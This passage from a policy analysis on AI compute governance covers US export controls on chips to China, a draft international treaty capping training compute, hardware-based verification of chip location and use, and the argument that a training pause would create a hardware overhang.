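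This gives a rough estimate for the remote access rule. China had about 1.9 million H100e within its borders at the end of 2025, and Huawei's output should add 0.9 million in 2026. If Chinese companies also rent 1 million abroad and lose all of it, *R* is 1.36 and the delay is about two months. If China adds another million at home in 2027 and its companies would have rented 2.8 million abroad by then without the rule, the delay rises to almost four months. Both estimates are probably too high because they leave out other Chinese chip makers, new imports and any licenses BIS grants. But the delay could be much longer for a developer that trains mostly on rented chips.

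A few months could matter because Chinese models are only months behind American ones. Supporters of the controls also warn against loosening them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. That is plausible, since Huawei would need more than three years at its 2026 rate to produce as much compute. The Council also claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That is harder to accept, because on Epoch AI's figures a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's current output.

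Chinese developers have stayed close despite having far less hardware, perhaps partly by copying. This is an objection to chip controls, but copying a general system wouldn't give them enough chips to use it widely. Going by the national shares, China could run about a seventh as many copies as the United States, even if a Chinese developer obtained the parameters on the first day.

### Whether denial builds up the rival

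Critics reply that the controls guarantee Chinese chip makers a market. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Huawei became China's main source of AI compute after Nvidia's exports paused. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company can no longer spare chips for foreign customers. Huawei can use the income and experience from its sales in China to improve its next chips.

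*AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) describes a reported plan by DeepSeek to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. Each chip is about half as fast as an H100, so the site would have around 80,000 H100 equivalents, as much as Horinger had in August. The site would use half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Hart reports a larger national target of 9,800 exaflops by 2030 (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second), with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. The target equals about 5 million H100e if the planners are counting 8-bit operations, or 10 million if they are counting 16-bit ones. OpenAI alone may have about 7 million H100e by the end of 2026. So even if the controls encouraged the whole program, China would still be far behind for the rest of the decade.

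The critics' case becomes stronger after 2030. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to make up for SMIC's older machines, and Chinese lithography machines may become available. Chinese memory makers are already catching up, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. A government that expects a general system within three or four years has good reason to deny chips now, but if it expects one in 2040, it has to worry more about creating a competitor that no longer needs American suppliers. China might have built its own chip industry anyway, since Washington had already restricted Huawei in 2019 and no Chinese government would want to depend on chips that a rival could cut off.

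Denying China chips could also provoke it to move against Taiwan, which would be more dangerous than China building its own factories. Competition for compute often led to such a move in the Intelligence Rising games. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the chip supply, so a war that closed TSMC's factories would hurt China more. This gives China a reason to avoid war, but stricter controls weaken it, because a country that can't buy TSMC's best chips loses less when the factories close.

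On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, ChinaTalk reports in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

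The proposal came a month before the US rule, so it can't be a response to that rule, though it may be a response to earlier rules. Its greatest effect could be on how fast a general system spreads. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports, but officials could still hold back a new model before its developer publishes the parameters. The worked forecast in which everyone can download a matching system by month 11 depends on nobody holding that system back.

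### What still works after the system appears

| Control | When a rival's compute starts to suffer | What the government needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Rented access | Within weeks | Operators that know who their customers are |
| Finished chips | Within weeks for deliveries, never for installed chips | Licensing and inspections |
| Foreign factories | After months | Checks on who designed each chip |
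| High-bandwidth memory | After the rival uses up its stockpile | Cooperation from South Korea |
| Lithography machines | After years | Cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan |

Access to rented chips is the quickest to cut off, because the operator can close an account without moving any hardware. BIS used its powers under a 2018 law to skip the usual public comment before the November rule took effect. It gave existing operators 90 days, but could allow fewer in an emergency.

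Suppose a general system appears at the end of 2026 and the United States bans all rentals to Chinese companies within a month. On the figures above, those companies would lose about 1 million H100e and keep 2.7 million. A ban on finished chips would stop new deliveries just as quickly, but it would leave those 2.7 million running. Governments therefore have a reason to be cautious about large exports when a general system might be close, because exported chips are very hard to get back and a refused sale can still go ahead later.

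Controls on memory and chipmaking machines work too slowly to be introduced only after a system shows general intelligence. Huawei is still building chips in 2026 with Samsung memory that it stockpiled before the controls of December 2024. SMIC's older machines limit China today because governments restricted sales of newer ones years ago.

Enforcement is also slow. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China, and the criminal case was still open in November 2026. A government that waited until a system showed general intelligence before asking who was using its chips would probably find out too late.

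A sudden ban would also reveal that something important had happened. If the leading developer had kept its system secret, rivals could learn about it from the emergency order and start gathering chips from other suppliers. A government can avoid this by setting up customer checks and license requirements in advance, then quietly refusing applications when it needs to restrict sales.

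## Controlling what AI chips are used for

Export controls restrict a rival but leave the leading developer free to train whatever it can afford. Under a training limit, everyone keeps their chips, but no one may use more than a set amount of compute to train a model. This would go further than Amodei's plan, which would slow the leading companies without capping the compute used for training.

Governments would aim such a limit at chips because the other ingredients of AI are easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that large clusters are easy to detect, their owners can keep people from using them, their operations can be counted, and only a few companies can make the chips.

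### How a training limit works

One detailed design is the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. The draft works roughly like this:

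1. Governments set thresholds. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs above 10²². Developers may add no more than 10²³ operations of further training to a model that already exists.
2. Owners move their clusters into declared sites. The rule covers any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments have 120 days to register them all.
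3. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. A factory that they can't track has to stop making AI chips.
4. Monitors check what the chips are doing. They can use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun a declared job to see whether the result matches. If they still can't tell, the owner has to switch the chips off.
5. Rivals check each other. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a run in writing, at the site, before it starts.

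The limit on unregistered clusters follows from the thresholds. If 16 H100s run at half their peak speed, the time they need to reach the banned level is

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16\times 1.979\times 10^{15}\times 0.5}\approx 6.3\times 10^{7}\text{ seconds}\approx 2\text{ years}$$

They would reach 10²² operations in about a week, so a small owner could do some training without approval but would find it impractical to break the ban.

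The ban is very strict by current standards. Reflection AI's Beam was trained with far less compute than the largest models, but still used more than three times the permitted amount. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes other proposals that set the ban at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. The higher limit would have allowed even Grok 4.

Existing law is much weaker. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, but it doesn't stop them from training it. A 2023 US executive order made developers report their largest training runs, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that both rules relied on the developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

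### Finding the chips

Verifying a limit requires keeping the use of registered chips within the rules, preventing new chips from being diverted, and finding existing chips that were never declared. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the threshold falls, the search for undeclared chips would fail first. Satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 H100e because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. Smaller sites are increasingly hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial buildings.

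That is a serious problem for the draft treaty. At 21% of peak speed, the rate Reflection's chips achieved, a site with 10,000 H100e would pass 10²⁴ operations in less than three days. To pass 10²⁷ in 100 days, a cheat would need about 280,000 H100e, almost as many as SpaceX has at Colossus 1. Although a high threshold leaves less room for error about which models are dangerous, it is far easier to verify.

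Sales records can fill some of the gap. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. The chips smuggled into China could be a large part of that.

Inspectors would also need access to sites that governments prefer to keep closed, including military ones. The START treaties are a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept anything similar for AI today, but might if they came to see it as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe.

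### Before and after a dangerous system exists

A limit on training is much easier to enforce than a limit on use. A developer may need tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. In a compact number format, Beam can run on four of the chips that serve it. Together, those four have about 1,150 gigabytes of memory and count as 10 H100e, while the draft treaty requires registration only above 1,280 gigabytes or 16 H100e. So anyone could legally run a model of Beam's size on an unregistered cluster.

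The treaty's drafters accept this because they don't consider current models catastrophically dangerous. If a dangerous general system existed, governments would have to find even clusters of this size and check what each was running. Deleting the system wouldn't be enough, because developers make many copies of a model during training, and Barnett writes that nobody has a way to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

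A system that can do AI research is especially hard to contain because it can look for better algorithms just by running. A limit on training doesn't prevent this, and any better algorithms the system finds would make the limit less effective.

Limits are easiest to impose before an apparently general system appears, which is also when the fewest people will see a need for them. ChatGPT and the Riemann proof changed minds because people could see what the systems had done. A government that waits for a demonstration this convincing may have to control how the existing system is used as well as the training of its successors.

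### How governments could lose the option

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make restraint harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. These are some of the main ones:

| Development | Effect on a training limit | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread to many owners and countries | Inspectors can't find enough of them | With difficulty |
| Developers learn to train across scattered sites | Small clusters can work together on a banned run | With difficulty |
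| Algorithms keep improving | A dangerous model needs less compute than the threshold | Almost impossible |
| A developer trains a dangerous model | Governments have to monitor inference too | Almost impossible |
| The developer releases it, or someone steals it | Anyone with a small cluster can run it | Almost impossible |
| States refuse inspections | Rivals can't trust each other's restraint | Yes |

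The political obstacles are mostly easier to reverse than the technical ones, because a new government can change its country's policy on inspections, but knowledge of an algorithm can't be taken back once researchers have it.

Training across scattered sites is still limited. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Beam has 50 times as many parameters. If the methods improve, governments could lower the size or memory at which a cluster has to register, though many more owners would then have to register.

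The spread of chips is the easiest of these problems to slow now. Barnett suggests that governments discourage direct sales to small buyers and promote cloud access, which keeps the hardware in a few large data centers. That would also give the big cloud companies even more control over who gets compute.

Barnett recommends acting early because nobody knows where the point of no return is. This is sensible for measures that impose little burden, such as keeping records of chip sales. It is less helpful for burdensome measures, since an unknown deadline is a reason to act early in any year, and a government can't use it to judge how much the delay is worth.

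### How quickly a fixed threshold loses force

Suppose the first apparently general system takes *X* operations to train, the threshold is *T*, and better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of *g* each year. A developer can train an equally capable system without breaking the limit after

$$t=\frac{\ln (X/T)}{\ln g}$$

years. Let *X* be 1.3 × 10²⁸, which is about what OpenAI could manage in 100 days with half its projected chips. The limit then holds for the following times.

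| Threshold | *g* = 1.5 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 23 years | 8.6 years | 4.1 years |
| 10²⁵ operations | 18 years | 6.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 10²⁷ operations | 6.3 years | 2.3 years | 1.1 years |

Lowering the threshold from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ extends a halt by a little over six years if *g* is 3. Halving *g* to 1.5 at the lower threshold adds almost 15 years. A long halt therefore depends more on slowing research than on where the threshold is set.

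A fixed limit on cluster size weakens in the same way. Scher and colleagues calculate that governments would have to cut the limit to a third of its previous level each year to keep the same assurance about what people can train. A limit of 16 H100e would fall to about 5 after one year and to less than one after three.

Low thresholds may work better than the table suggests, because many past improvements saved much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. A strict limit would also stop developers from testing new methods at full scale. But the table may understate the problem of copying. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers, or make it more capable by running it for longer, and neither adds much to the total compute used for training.

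For these reasons the draft treaty also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to such research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but says some aren't ready to use. Most governments would also find a ban on research much harder to defend than a rule about data centers. Monitoring these researchers would achieve little once AI systems could do the research themselves.

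Sastry and colleagues say that compute policy can change the pace of AI progress, but that better algorithms and chips limit its effect. On this view, compute policy affects when a capability spreads more than whether it spreads. Even a delay of two or three years could be valuable if governments and companies used it to prepare.

### What the chips themselves could prove

Inspectors would have less to do if chips could provide evidence of how they are used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanisms that could show how much compute a training run used, which chips took part, and where a chip is. Another kind of mechanism would let a chip work only while it had a valid license.

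Checking location is the closest to being ready. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

$$d=\frac{ct}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers. Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s, according to Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. In July 2026, senators planned to add a bill that would make such checks standard, the Chip Security Act, to the annual defense bill, according to Senator Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

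Knowing a chip's location helps enforce export controls, but enforcing a training limit also requires counting operations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing a second processor into the same tamper-proof case as the AI chip, where it has access to all the data going in and out. This processor could certify that a model took less than a certain amount of compute without revealing the exact amount or how the model works. It could also certify that a set of chips had never trained a model above the limit.

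Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is feasible, but early versions may be less secure. Even a perfect version would provide no information about undeclared chips that don't have the device, so it can't replace the search for hidden sites.

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-based mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. Cloud companies' records, power meters and physical inspections are available now. Software can recognize AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to fool it. Counting operations on the chip, proving how a model was trained and building in an off switch need more research. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip counting would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the chips would take another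 four years to spread widely.

Chips with the device could spread faster than that if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year. If every chip sold from the start of 2027 had the device, they would provide about 60% of the world's compute by the end of that year. But older chips equivalent to some 53 million H100s would remain, far more than a frontier training run needs. Scher and colleagues hope engineers could retrofit old chips in one to two years if inspectors already know where they are.

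An off switch also raises a political problem, because few countries will want to depend on chips that a rival can disable. Designers could require several governments to agree before a chip shuts down, but a country might then doubt that the others would ever agree to disable a cheater's chips.

### The objection that limits create an overhang

Critics of a training limit argue that chips would pile up while it lasts, making the jump in AI capabilities larger when it ends. *Are we in an AI overhang?* describes a different situation, in which spare hardware exists because nobody has realized what it could do. With a training limit, everyone would know what the spare chips could do, and only the rule would keep them from using those chips for larger training runs.

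Suppose governments freeze the size of the largest training run for two years. Companies still buy chips to serve their customers, so the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year and ends up 6.25 times as large. If methods also improve threefold a year, they become nine times as efficient. On the day the freeze ends, a developer could train a model with

$$6.25\times 9\approx 56$$

times the effective compute of the last permitted run. Without the freeze, the same growth would have come through several generations of models. Safety researchers could have studied each one, and the public could have got used to it. After the freeze, it could all come in a single generation, with plenty of chips to run the result. Followers would also have had two years to catch up, so more companies might be racing at the end than at the start.

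Past pauses in other technologies may not be good evidence that a pause on AI would work. A commenter on AI Impacts' blog argued that many technologies are held back mainly by research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause. But AI may be held back by compute, which keeps getting cheaper even if nobody is training frontier models.

The growing stock also makes cheating more tempting. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind. At first the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader, so the leader has time to discover the cheating and respond. Compute doubles every six months in the model, and after two years of pause the follower would need only 5.7 months.

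Each country has to spend more on monitoring as that time shrinks, until the agreement is no longer worth the cost. In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. The inputs are illustrative, so the exact figures mean little. But judging by the model, a five-year pause like the one the AI Futures Project has proposed for the United States and China would need much cheaper monitoring or much slower growth in compute.

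Governments could also slow that growth by limiting chip production. The draft treaty lets them cap the number of AI chips made each year, leaving enough to replace old ones and expand the stock modestly. If the world's stock grew only 10% a year and restrictions on research cut the gain from better methods to 1.5-fold a year, effective compute would rise 2.7-fold during a two-year freeze instead of 56-fold. Capping chips alone would allow an 11-fold rise, and restricting research alone would allow a 14-fold rise.

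This answers the objection well, but it makes the policy far more expensive. Customers already want more computing power than they can get. A government might be willing to limit training but refuse to shrink one of its largest industries.

Extra chips could also make the period after a pause safer, if developers don't use them all to go faster. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a company that normally spends half its compute on making its models more capable. If its compute quadruples each year and it starts *τ* years late, it can follow the same path at the same speed with a share of only

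$$0.5\times 4^{-\tau}$$

If a company uses half its compute for AI development before a one-year delay, the same amount would be an eighth of its compute afterward, leaving much more for safety research. But a company in a race would be more likely to keep using half and develop AI faster, so governments would still need a rule about how developers use the chips after the pause.

Some people have drawn the opposite conclusion from the overhang argument, that developers should advance as fast as possible so that the best systems always need most of the available hardware and no sudden jump can occur. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* replies that racing would leave an overhang anyway. Once a developer finishes training a system, the chips that trained it can run copies of it. A system that at first needed a large fraction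 of the world's compute might also soon find ways to run on much less.

The first of these points is hard to dispute, given how many copies a training cluster can run. Racing also adds to the stock of chips. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, and then set about building far more computing hardware. Racing could prevent an overhang only if it didn't increase chip production.

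Even so, a temporary freeze could well produce the jump that critics fear if it limits only training and ends on a fixed date. Governments could reduce this danger by raising the threshold in steps. If they doubled the permitted effective compute every three months, a 56-fold rise would take about 17 months. But inspectors would have to keep enforcing the limit throughout that period, when a developer with idle chips would have the most to gain by breaking it.
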